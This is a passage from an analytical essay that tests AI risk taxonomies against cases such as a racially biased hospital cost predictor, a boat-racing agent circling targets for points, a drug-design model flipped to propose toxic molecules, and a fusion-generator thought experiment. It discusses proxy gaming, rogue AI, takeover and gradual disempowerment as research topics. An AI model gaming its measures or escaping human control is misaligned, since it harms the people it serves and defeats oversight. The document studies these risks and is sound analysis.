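- Social media platforms use time on site as a sign that users find the content valuable, and their software often selects enraging or addictive posts.
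- A hospital program uses the cost of a patient's care as a sign of how much care the patient needs, and underestimates the needs of Black patients.
- A program that plays the boat-racing game CoastRunners gets points for hitting targets, and learns to circle three of them forever without finishing the race.

The boat program is also narrow, but it chooses one action after another within its game. The other two score people or posts, and a person or another system acts on the scores. Neither is more intelligent than people in any general sense.

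Hendrycks and colleagues explain all of these with Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", though they admit that this summary is too simple. Points and finishing probably go together among people who are trying to win the race, but they stop going together once a program searches for points alone. Similarly, tails gave the officials in Hanoi a decent count of dead rats until people could sell the tails.

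For the hospital program, this explanation doesn't work nearly as well.

### The hospital cost predictor

American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because these programs are expensive, hospitals use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access to its inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes.

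The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White from 2013 to 2015. The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, which include age, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care will cost the following year. The hospital automatically selects patients above the 97th percentile for the program. For patients above the 55th, it asks their doctors to consider enrollment.

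Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records to compare the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer cutoff by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

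Yet the tool predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so equal costs didn't mean equal health. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transportation, work and child care. They also cite evidence that Black patients have less trust in the health care system and that doctors perceive them differently. If a group receives less care than it needs, an accurate prediction of its costs will underestimate its needs.

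Cost was still a reasonable measure to try, because sicker people usually cost more, insurers already have the figures, and the programs exist partly to save money. Nonprofit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar tools. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

To find out how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only what each had to predict. They then looked at the patients whom each one placed in the top 3% of risk:

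| Target of the prediction | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new group accounted for somewhat less of the spending and more of the illness, which presumably suits a program for sick people better.

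The tool's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on a larger, national sample of about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and the excess fell 84% to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept the same enrollment rate at each level of risk but chosen patients at random within each level, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each level would have made it 26.9%. Doctors made many of the final decisions, but they were not much of a safeguard because they largely followed the score.

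### Is "rogue" the right word?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe cost as "one factor" the tool used to assess risk. Past costs were among its inputs, but more importantly, future cost was its target. If the manufacturer had deleted past costs from the inputs, the tool would still have predicted spending.

This also makes the case a poor example of gaming. Unlike the boat program, which found a loophole its designers hadn't thought of, the hospital tool found none. The gap between cost and need existed before anyone wrote the software. As far as the study shows, the link between cost and illness didn't collapse when hospitals began to rely on it. A more intelligent predictor would have estimated spending more accurately but been wrong about need in much the same way.

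It is closer to the bracket program, whose search favored designs with inflated scores. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs likewise favors those who spend a lot for their state of health. Unlike the bracket program's random errors, these errors followed race. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* also treats the case as a mismatch between target and proxy, not as model bias in the usual sense.

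In a weak sense, the tool did pursue a goal against the interests of the people it scored. But "rogue" suggests that its owners had lost control of it. They still had control but didn't know that something was wrong. Any hospital could have ignored the scores, and the manufacturer was able to test a new target as soon as the researchers suggested one.

Most of the remedies for rogue AIs would therefore have done little good. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international off-switch that would let countries rapidly deactivate dangerous systems. Hospitals could already switch this tool off, but that would not have given them a better way to choose patients. They also want cloud companies to be liable for helping rogue systems survive, which would not have mattered here because the tool did nothing to keep itself running.

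Honesty research aims to make a model's outputs match its internal "beliefs", but the hospital tool was not deceptive. It predicted costs accurately. Transparency research might have shown which inputs mattered most, but nobody needed to look inside the model to learn that it was predicting cost. The closest match is research on making proxies robust, which includes detecting when a system is exploiting a measure, but preventing exploitation would not have changed what the tool predicted.

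Hendrycks and colleagues propose that companies not deploy AI in high-risk settings until they have conclusively shown it to be safe. If a regulator had counted hospital care as high-risk and demanded evidence about patients' health, the bias might have come out earlier. But the paper's own examples are systems with open-ended goals, like making as much money as possible, and systems in critical infrastructure that would be very costly to shut down.

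The remedies for organizational risk fit better, since an audit or a staged release might have revealed the problem while only a few hospitals were using the tool. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives an organizational explanation, suggesting that data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians each lacked knowledge that could have exposed the bias. However, it wrongly presents the findings as limited to one hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the tool is typical and report the manufacturer's national results.

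An audit would have helped only if it had covered the choice of prediction target. *Representational Veracity* argues that a conventional check would have found cost to be a reliable measure and approved the model. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the much more relevant question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Answering it need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that identified the less biased target from 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available.

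The hospital tool is hard to place among the four sources. The paper uses it as an example in the section on rogue AIs, but its definition of rogue AIs excludes the tool. It can count as an organizational risk if "accident" covers a decision that looked reasonable but turned out badly, and the remedies in that category suit it better. The case involves no malice, and the study offers little sign of a race, especially since nonprofit and government developers made the same choice. In Critch and Russell's tree, the tool would probably fall under Type 3, worse than expected, and their advice to check directly whether people benefit is close to what the researchers did.

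### What can be said for the scheme

Hendrycks and colleagues present the main sources of catastrophic risk as places to intervene, and they devote a section to how the sources combine. They never claim that their categories are exclusive. For example, a company in a race might spend less on information security, and criminals might steal a dangerous system as a result. That disaster would involve three of the four sources, and something useful could be done about each, so a strict rule that put it in one category would lose information.

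Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also say in advance that they will use small, concrete examples to show how each risk could grow into a catastrophe. On this reading, the hospital tool is meant to show that a sensible-looking proxy can fail badly, which is a good reason to worry about giving proxies to much more capable systems. It isn't meant as an example of a rogue AI. The paper's conclusion supports this reading, because it describes proxy gaming as a mechanism that "might give rise to" rogue AIs. In their answers to common questions at the end, they add that AI could do harm through proxy gaming without seeking power, and that a system needs only a few specific abilities to be dangerous.

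I find it easy to imagine the hospital case growing in this way.

If a hospital gave an AI agent the goal of keeping predicted costs down and let it manage appointments, the agent might discover that long waits discourage people from seeking care, which lowers costs but leaves them sicker. Exploiting that effect would be real gaming of the proxy, and a more capable agent would be better at it.

But the harm in the actual study became large because many hospitals adopted tools with the same kind of target and doctors mostly went along with the scores, not because the software got more intelligent or gained new powers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that more intelligent systems will be better at gaming proxies, which is plausible for agents but has little bearing on a simple tool in very wide use. Their warning under organizational risks that flaws can take years to discover is more relevant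 to such a tool.

The scheme has stayed much the same since 2023. Hendrycks used it for the opening chapter of a 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, where he keeps the four sources in the same order and again discusses how they are connected. Proxy gaming is still the first topic under rogue AIs.

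## Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh also cites the study of the hospital cost predictor as an example of a "social risk". Writers on AI usually keep social risks, such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy, apart from existential ones because the effects of social risks are more local and easier to reverse. Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake, because enough social harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. She therefore sorts existential risks by the path that leads to catastrophe.

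According to the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or permanent decline. Kasirzadeh states this hypothesis in terms of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Her main illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills everyone because people might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

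According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

The two hypotheses differ in three ways:

- Source of the disturbance: in the decisive case, it is a single superintelligence. In the accumulative case, it is many AI systems that each cause local problems.
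- How it spreads: a superintelligence can reach practically every system that society depends on. Ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters, such as finance or the news, and the trouble passes from one cluster to another.
- How the catastrophe develops: a superintelligence gains resources, which help it gain more, and nothing holds it back in the way that a shortage of prey holds back predators. In the accumulative case, damage builds up slowly and society gets worse at correcting it.

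Kasirzadeh takes this way of thinking from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A bug in one AI model might cause errors in programs that rely on its output, and those errors might grow as further programs build on them. Past some threshold, another small disturbance can abruptly change the whole system, as when a glass shatters under increasing pressure.

### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

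Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a scenario called "MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI is part of almost everything, including mirrors and refrigerators. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

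Kasirzadeh doesn't separate narrow tools from agents, but the software in the scenario divides roughly like this:

| Part of the scenario | Narrow tools | Assistants or agents |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfake generators and recommenders | Assistants that adapt their persuasion to people's responses |
| Insecurity threats | Software that helps design pathogens | Botnets (networks of hijacked devices) with "agentic abilities" |
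| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Monitoring and prediction software | None described |
| Economic destabilization | Trading programs and automated enforcement of sanctions | Systems that replace workers and handle their own maintenance and improvement |
| Rights infringement | Software that profiles people | None described |

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of deepfakes and disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

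Narrow tools cause much of the weakening in this scenario. The cyberattack seems more likely to come from agents, since the botnets can already attack power grids, although Kasirzadeh doesn't specify who organized it. But the accumulative hypothesis allows the final shock to come from outside, so a solar storm could presumably replace the cyberattack. A version of MISTER without any agents is therefore possible, though it would not include the assistants or most of the unemployment.

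The disruptions in the scenario do not all seem to be "lower-severity". Losing 40% of jobs would be a disaster even without a power failure, and so would a successful attack with an engineered pathogen. The scenario shows how several very large harms might combine, which is easier to believe than a collapse from many small ones.

In a footnote, Kasirzadeh explains that she focuses on human-level AI and superintelligence because influential writers and companies do. She adds that her core argument also holds for narrower systems with "extreme, uncontrollable capabilities in specific domains".

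In the other footnote, Kasirzadeh suggests why research on existential and social risk have had so little contact. Discussions of decisive risk developed around reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards, so they focused on threats from agents. Research on social harm also covered other kinds of software. Kasirzadeh mentions differences in worldview too, but the technical history alone could explain why a program that only predicts hospital costs rarely came up in discussions of human extinction.

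### When harms accumulate

Whether harms accumulate depends on recovery as well as on the harms themselves. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, and AI-related harm removes 6 points in each period. A severe shock, such as a continent-wide blackout, would remove 40 points, so collapse becomes possible once resilience falls below 40.

If recovery restores 4 points per period, the society loses a net 2 points each period. It has 40 points left after 30 periods and 38 after 31. At that point, a blackout it could easily have survived at the start could destroy it. If recovery restores 6 points, the society is back at 100 at the end of every period and the danger never grows. Total harm over 31 periods is 186 points in both cases, so measuring harm alone would not show which society was in trouble.

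Kasirzadeh's hypothesis adds that a society's ability to recover declines over time. Suppose recovery starts at 6 points but falls by 0.1 each period, perhaps because people gradually lose trust in courts and newspapers. The society still has almost 85 points after 18 periods but only 37 after 36, even though the harm in each period stays the same.

Recovery can also increase as resilience falls, because the society makes more effort when things get worse. Suppose recovery starts at 4 points and rises by 1 point for every 10 points of resilience lost. Resilience then levels off at 80, where harm and recovery are both 6. The society is permanently worse off, but it doesn't approach the threshold.

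Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticizes Kasirzadeh for leaving out this kind of response, objecting that her feedback loops only make risks worse while people look on passively. History suggests that people do resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm machinery was broken in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023.

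The criticism is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative pathway includes temporary recoveries, and she describes citizens who resist surveillance. But she doesn't explain what produces the recoveries, and in her account resistance leads governments to add more surveillance. Jedlička doesn't assume that opposition makes society safer either, since it could lead to major social conflict, which in the example would remove points instead of restoring them.

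The example also greatly simplifies resilience by treating it as one number. Kasirzadeh offers no such measure and leaves the choice of thresholds to future work. She recommends computer simulations to study how feedback loops interact and what signs might show that a society is close to a threshold.

### Cases that fit neither pathway

Suppose a malicious expert uses a narrow biological model to design a virus that kills nearly everyone within a year. This resembles the decisive pathway in how the virus spreads and how fast the catastrophe develops, but the cause is a person using a narrow tool rather than a superintelligence. Transformer argues that large cyberattacks and helping amateurs build a dirty bomb wouldn't require general AI either.

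Kasirzadeh's footnote on narrow systems almost covers this case, but it refers to "uncontrollable" capabilities, and the expert controls the model. The accumulative hypothesis doesn't fit either, because the virus would be just as deadly in a healthy society. The simplest fix would be to let the decisive pathway include any abrupt existential catastrophe in which AI played a necessary part. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that other pathways may exist, so she doesn't claim that her two hypotheses are exhaustive.

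Her remedies for decisive risk would help only partly with the virus. She recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. The emergency response would be useful in a pandemic, but monitors watching for superintelligence might overlook a small biological model.

The scheme also excludes large harms that heal or level off, in this case because they aren't existential. In the invented example, the society that always returns to 100 still suffers 6 points of harm in every period, and the one that settles at 80 never recovers what it lost, but neither is heading for collapse.

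The hospital tool seems to be a case like this. It did widespread harm, but changing the prediction target removed most of the measured bias. It could belong to the accumulative pathway only if it contributed to a wider decline, for example by making patients distrust hospitals. Even then, it would be part of an existential risk only if society was failing to recover, and would otherwise be an ordinary injustice.

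Kasirzadeh's remedy for accumulative risk fits the hospital tool better than the definition does. The proposal is a network of oversight bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they track threats to the whole banking system. A health regulator in such a network could have carried out the kind of audit the hospital tool needed.

The two pathways can also be hard to tell apart, since both may include a sudden event. One test is whether the event would have been enough by itself. A shock of 120 points destroys even the healthiest society in the example, so it is decisive. A shock of 90 points destroys a society only after some weakening, so it counts as accumulative, although the shock causes most of the damage. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) state in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that gradual trajectories and identifiable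 incidents are not mutually exclusive.

### Objections and a weaker reading

Kasirzadeh replies to two objections. The first is that a collapse of civilization isn't an existential catastrophe, since civilizations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or permanent ruin. She answers that the modern world is much more closely connected than any past civilization, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere.

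This is a good argument that a collapse could be global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, since survivors might rebuild. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an argument that a collapse with no eventual recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. Close connections can also speed up recovery, as when one country sends food or vaccines to another.

The other objection is that nobody can track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as an advantage because it directs attention to the connections that regulators need to monitor. She admits that the monitoring systems would need a lot of development. But until researchers can say where the thresholds are, it will be difficult to tell a slowly failing society from one that has leveled off.

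Kasirzadeh also gives a practical reason to think about accumulation. Separate groups of researchers and regulators deal with social, catastrophic, extreme and existential risks, each with their own terms and methods. She calls this the "risk fragmentation problem" and argues that risks can build up unnoticed in the gaps between the groups. The accumulative hypothesis could connect their efforts, and she says a weaker version, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", could too.

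She doesn't develop the weaker version, but it avoids much of the first objection because the damage no longer has to be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population but still allows eventual recovery. Under that definition, the collapse of a society that fell below 40 points and later rebuilt would count, but harm that never builds up would still be excluded.

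Li and colleagues use "accumulative AI risk" more broadly, without requiring that the harm end in catastrophe. In their example, someone repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is reasonable and sympathetic, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user may find it harder to consider other explanations. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate, and stress that repeated use can also be helpful. Their definition covers many more everyday harms, but it no longer distinguishes them from threats to civilization.

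### Ngo and Christiano on slow catastrophe

Under the accumulative hypothesis, tools without agency could contribute to an existential catastrophe. Ngo and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed a related question in the Alignment Forum version of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* and its comments.

Christiano argued in an earlier essay that humans steer the future by thinking and talking about what they want, but that new forms of reasoning "honed by trial-and-error" will gradually take over. Trial and error favors goals that are easy to measure. Corporations might end up manipulating consumers and regulators, and police departments might end up suppressing complaints to create a false sense of security. Eventually the system would become too complex for people to correct.

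Ngo read this as an argument about narrow tools and doubted that they could do such things. To learn extortion, a program would need feedback on whether a particular scheme leads to an arrest several months later. To hide a rise in crime, police software would have to keep surveys from revealing it and overcome the objections of the people involved. A system that could do this would need general reasoning and long-term planning, so it would be a misaligned agent rather than a narrow tool.

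Ngo also doubted that anyone would have to put up with such software. The biggest technology companies have large cash reserves, so competition doesn't force them to use it, and governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily. New technologies usually do more good than harm, and people would have an unusually strong reason to stop a use of AI that threatened catastrophe. Ngo expected the effects of millions of programs with simple goals to mostly cancel out.

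Christiano hadn't meant to single out narrow tools. He explained that the systems he had in mind understand the world in detail. Their developers are the ones who work by trial and error, choosing systems that get good results without understanding how those systems reason. He agreed that non-agentic reasoning isn't concerning if "agentic" covers everything that steers the future.

Ngo asked about Facebook's news feed, which he saw as weakly steering the future toward political polarization without being an agent. Christiano thought it did so only in the way that a toaster steers the world toward more toast. The feed's short-term choices happen to cause polarization, and improving the feed wouldn't make it better at causing it. He considered A/B testing much closer to steering. In an A/B test, a company tries two versions of a product on different users and keeps the better one. Testing over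 more users and longer periods would push the future toward whatever the company was selecting for. The outer loop in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues is a small version of this selection.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about what AI systems learn from training. Ngo expected that people would check a deployed system far more thoroughly than developers can check each training example, with whole academic disciplines studying its effects. An AI that had learned only to score well in training would probably fail those checks. Christiano expected the difference to be smaller. If developers train a system on people's ratings after a week and then evaluate it on ratings after a year, both are ratings, and a system could do well on them without giving people what they really want.

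By the end, Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument, and Christiano thought his original story was probably unrealistic in many of its details. Christiano also said that a slow catastrophe might become abrupt, unless people were too disorganized to fight back. In Kasirzadeh's terms, it could begin on the accumulative pathway and end on the decisive one.

Christiano's answer about the news feed doesn't rule out the accumulative hypothesis, which requires AI systems to cause damage, not to influence the long-term future. A toaster has no such influence, but a faulty toaster that sells in the millions can still burn down many houses. Ngo's expectation that people will stop harmful uses of AI is a more serious challenge, because it implies that recovery will usually keep up with harm.

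### Later uses and gradual disempowerment

*The AI Risk Spectrum* applies Kasirzadeh's distinction only to "systemic" risks, which come from how AI fits into society and don't require any single system to behave badly. It lists five accumulative kinds: epistemic erosion (growing difficulty in telling truth from fiction), concentration of power, mass unemployment, lock-in of present values, and enfeeblement (people losing skills because they depend on AI). A separate category for misuse covers the expert with the engineered virus, so that case no longer falls between the two pathways.

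*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses the accumulative hypothesis to argue that safety researchers should pay attention to jobs. If AI makes prosperity less widely shared and impairs learning, the effects of the resulting polarization could cascade into an existential catastrophe. Whether this happens depends on how well governments and workers respond.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include accumulative risk among five catastrophic risks they consider largely independent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking.) The other four are takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of AGI, a war to prevent a rival from building it, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that do what individuals ask. They define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably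 bad, which is a lower bar than extinction. But their description of accumulative risk ends in "irrecoverable collapse", so they use Kasirzadeh's weaker label for something close to her stronger hypothesis.

They point out that making AI follow its users' intentions would directly remove only the first of these risks, takeover by misaligned AGI. Accumulative risk also calls for social measures, such as making institutions more resilient, and these take time. Democracies pass laws slowly even when people agree about the problem. Countries that race to build AGI would therefore face more disruption and have less time to recover.

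The gradual transfer of power on this list comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumers have money mainly because they can work, and a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to listen to them. If AI replaces human labor and thinking, this dependence on people weakens. Companies that profit from the change can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse.

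In the milder version, "relative disempowerment", people stay rich while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions. Growth is excellent by the usual measures, but more and more of it serves purposes unrelated to people. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The milder version of gradual disempowerment fits neither of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis involves an abrupt event, and the accumulative one involves a trigger and a collapse, but humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any of these. It therefore makes sense for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to list gradual disempowerment separately from accumulative risk.

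Gradual disempowerment also depends much less on narrow tools. Kulveit and colleagues note that past machines automated particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex work, such as knowing what to calculate. Their argument is about AI that can compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking. They note that people have already delegated some choices to automated systems in product recommendations, trading and logistics, but humans still make most of the decisions in the economy.

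## A drug-design model turned toward toxic molecules

Hendrycks and colleagues mention a drug-design model under malicious use. Unlike the hospital tool, which did harm that nobody wanted, this model has not hurt anyone, but its owners discovered that they could use it to design weapons by changing what it searched for.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new drugs. In 2020, the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited it to speak about how people might misuse such software. The company's molecule generator works much like the bracket program. It proposes molecules, scores them and searches for higher scores, and it normally penalizes predicted toxicity. For the talk, the scientist Fabio Urbina, the chief executive Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed the scoring to reward toxicity instead. In less than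 six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the program did this "entirely on its own". That fairly describes the six hours, but people chose the new objective, set the threshold and started the run. Although Hendrycks and colleagues mention the changed reward one sentence earlier, the phrase makes a program that proposes and scores molecules sound like an agent. The program had a precise objective, but it only produced a list and had no way to act on the world.

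### What the experiment did not show

The 40,000 molecules were only predictions, and nobody made or tested any of them. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line, and they decided not to narrow the list down, even by computer.

Predicted toxicity is a proxy for actual toxicity, and picking the highest of 40,000 scores favors molecules that the predictor overrates, just as picking the best of 1,000 brackets did. Some of the top-ranked molecules would therefore be less toxic than predicted. An attacker would still need only one molecule that works, but finding it would take the laboratory work that the experiment left out.

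Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs show "time and again" how something possible in theory can fail in practice. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins, replied in the same article that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the process. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the idea an "unreasonable spectre" and remarks that the world has enough chemical weapons already. That last point is a good one, because a longer list of poisons doesn't help an attacker much if the main difficulty is making and spreading them.

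*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a similar gap between computer and laboratory in biology. In one study, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. But in a randomized study of 153 people, mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. According to a later analysis, such studies understate the risk, partly because newer models give better practical guidance. This evidence is about chatbots, so it bears only indirectly on a molecule generator. The paper also reports that nobody has yet published a case in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked.

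### The researchers and an attacker

If an attacker got hold of the program and made the same change, the software, the objective and the list of molecules could all be identical to the researchers', and the difference would be in what people did with the list.

The researchers stopped, left details out of their paper and had the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approve it before they submitted it to a journal. The journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the paper still came out by accident, before anyone had told the researchers. An attacker, instead of stopping, would keep the list of molecules secret and look for a way to make one of them.

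Someone watching only the computer could not tell the two apart. AI companies already have this problem with general-purpose models. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had stopped five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of the cases, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses in order to study them. The company found it difficult to determine intent, especially when sophisticated users can hide their motives.

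None of the three taxonomies covers the demonstration itself, because it did no harm, but they would cover an attack using the toxic molecules if it killed enough people.

In the accountability tree, the attack's type depends on whether the attacker counts as a creator, a problem the tree has with users in general. The attacker plausibly counts as one here, because they had to alter the program's objective. If so, the attack is Type 5, criminal weaponization, or Type 6 if the attacker works for a state. If the company remains the creator, its paper is unusually good evidence of what it expected. Urbina and colleagues write that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us", so they saw no substantial risk. The attack is then Type 2 or Type 3, depending on whether they expected their program to have a major impact on society.

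The company has known about the risk since preparing its talk, however, so misuse of the program today would fall under Type 4, willful indifference. As with the stress chatbot, the label seems unfair, because the company published a warning and proposed ways to restrict access. The tree has no question about precautions, so it would assign the same type to a company that ignored what it had learned.

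The remedy for Type 5 is to release software that other people can't turn to harmful ends. It fits this case well and is close to what Urbina and colleagues suggested. Users would join a waiting list while somebody checked their credentials, and they would reach the model only through an interface that could limit the objectives they set and the number of molecules they received. Ekins also recommends ethics training for computing students and "a human in the loop". Training might have helped the company notice the danger sooner, but a human in the loop wouldn't stop an attacker, because the attacker would be that human.

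An interface also protects a model only if people can't get the model another way. The review by Chan and colleagues cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Analysts examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 61.5% of those they rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how hard it was to obtain.

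The attacker's case fits easily under malicious use in the four-source scheme, and restricted access and identity checks are sensible remedies. If the attacker had stolen the list from a careless laboratory, the case would also fall under organizational risks. That overlap would be harmless because better security and tighter access don't conflict.

Kasirzadeh's two pathways fit this case less well. Her accumulative scenario includes design software among its "insecurity threats", alongside surveillance and job losses. That classification suits a series of attacks that frighten people and use up a society's capacity to recover. But a single attack could be abrupt, and it would then fit neither pathway, like the expert's engineered virus.

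Unlike a virus, a toxic molecule doesn't copy itself, so the number of victims depends on how much of it somebody can make and spread. Bettelheim and Owens cite a 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts in which the top concern was biology that could start a pandemic, not chemical attacks. A chemical attack is therefore more likely than an attack with a virus to be sudden without being existential. In that case, neither pathway covers it unless it contributes to a wider decline.

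### When nobody turns the tool

A design tool can also be dangerous when nobody has changed its objective. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model, "GPT-N", for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works as promised. The user shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power.

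The generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. The user could have learned this from GPT-N but never thought to ask. Once the plans have spread, nobody can withdraw them, and other people eventually work out that the design can be made into a bomb.

GPT-N can discuss anything, so it is not a narrow tool. A program that only designed generators would be worse in one respect, because even a user who thought of the question couldn't ask it. The bracket program has the same limitation. It can report stiffness per kilogram but can't answer questions about corrosion.

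Wentworth concludes that tool AI is not inherently safe. A table saw is safe if its operator uses it safely, which is usually enough because people can see how a saw might hurt them. But people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them to understand, and they are least likely to know what to ask about those problems. Wentworth compares these users to a two-year-old playing on top of a table saw.

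The argument is also statistical, because a system's designers gamble once if they deal with a danger themselves, while leaving it to users adds a gamble with every use. Suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a question as important as the one about the bomb. The chance that at least one user has missed it is 63% after 1,000 users and over 99% after 5,000.

Most of the four sources do not apply to this story. Nobody is in a race, and nobody has malicious intent when the plans go online. The user is a person in a garage, so there is no careless organization, unless GPT-N's developer counts as one for not anticipating the question. GPT-N did what the user wanted and concealed nothing, so it is not a rogue AI. If somebody later sets off a bomb on purpose, that is malicious use, but restricting access to GPT-N at that stage would not help because the plans are already widely available.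 If a badly built generator explodes by accident, malicious use does not apply either.

The accountability tree classifies every case. GPT-N's developer presumably expects it to have a major impact on society and, in this story, sees no substantial risk, so the harm is Type 3, worse than expected. The remedy for Type 3 is to check directly whether people benefit, but here they do, perhaps for years, so the check would find nothing wrong. Critch and Russell's advice for Type 2 is more useful because it involves predicting what happens when a great many copies are in use, and a generator in one garage threatens hardly anyone outside the neighborhood.

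Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis fits better than one might expect. Each bomb is a local disaster, the bombs come from many unconnected people, and each explosion leaves society less able to cope with the next. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective would also apply, since the plans change what any angry person can do.

A more ordinary version of this problem arises in biology. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that assessments of AI and biological risk have focused on intentional misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. AI lets more people attempt advanced experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that work at the margins of the usual safety procedures. GovAI calls them "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are harmless or ambiguous. The organizational risk category covers an understaffed laboratory reasonably well, but it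 covers a hobbyist about as poorly as it covers the person with the fusion generator.

### Replies to the thought experiment

In the discussion under Wentworth's essay, one commenter objects that *nothing* is inherently safe. People who favor tool AI usually claim only that a tool wouldn't be working against its users. The fusion story doesn't contradict that claim, because GPT-N isn't trying to hide that its design could be used to build a bomb.

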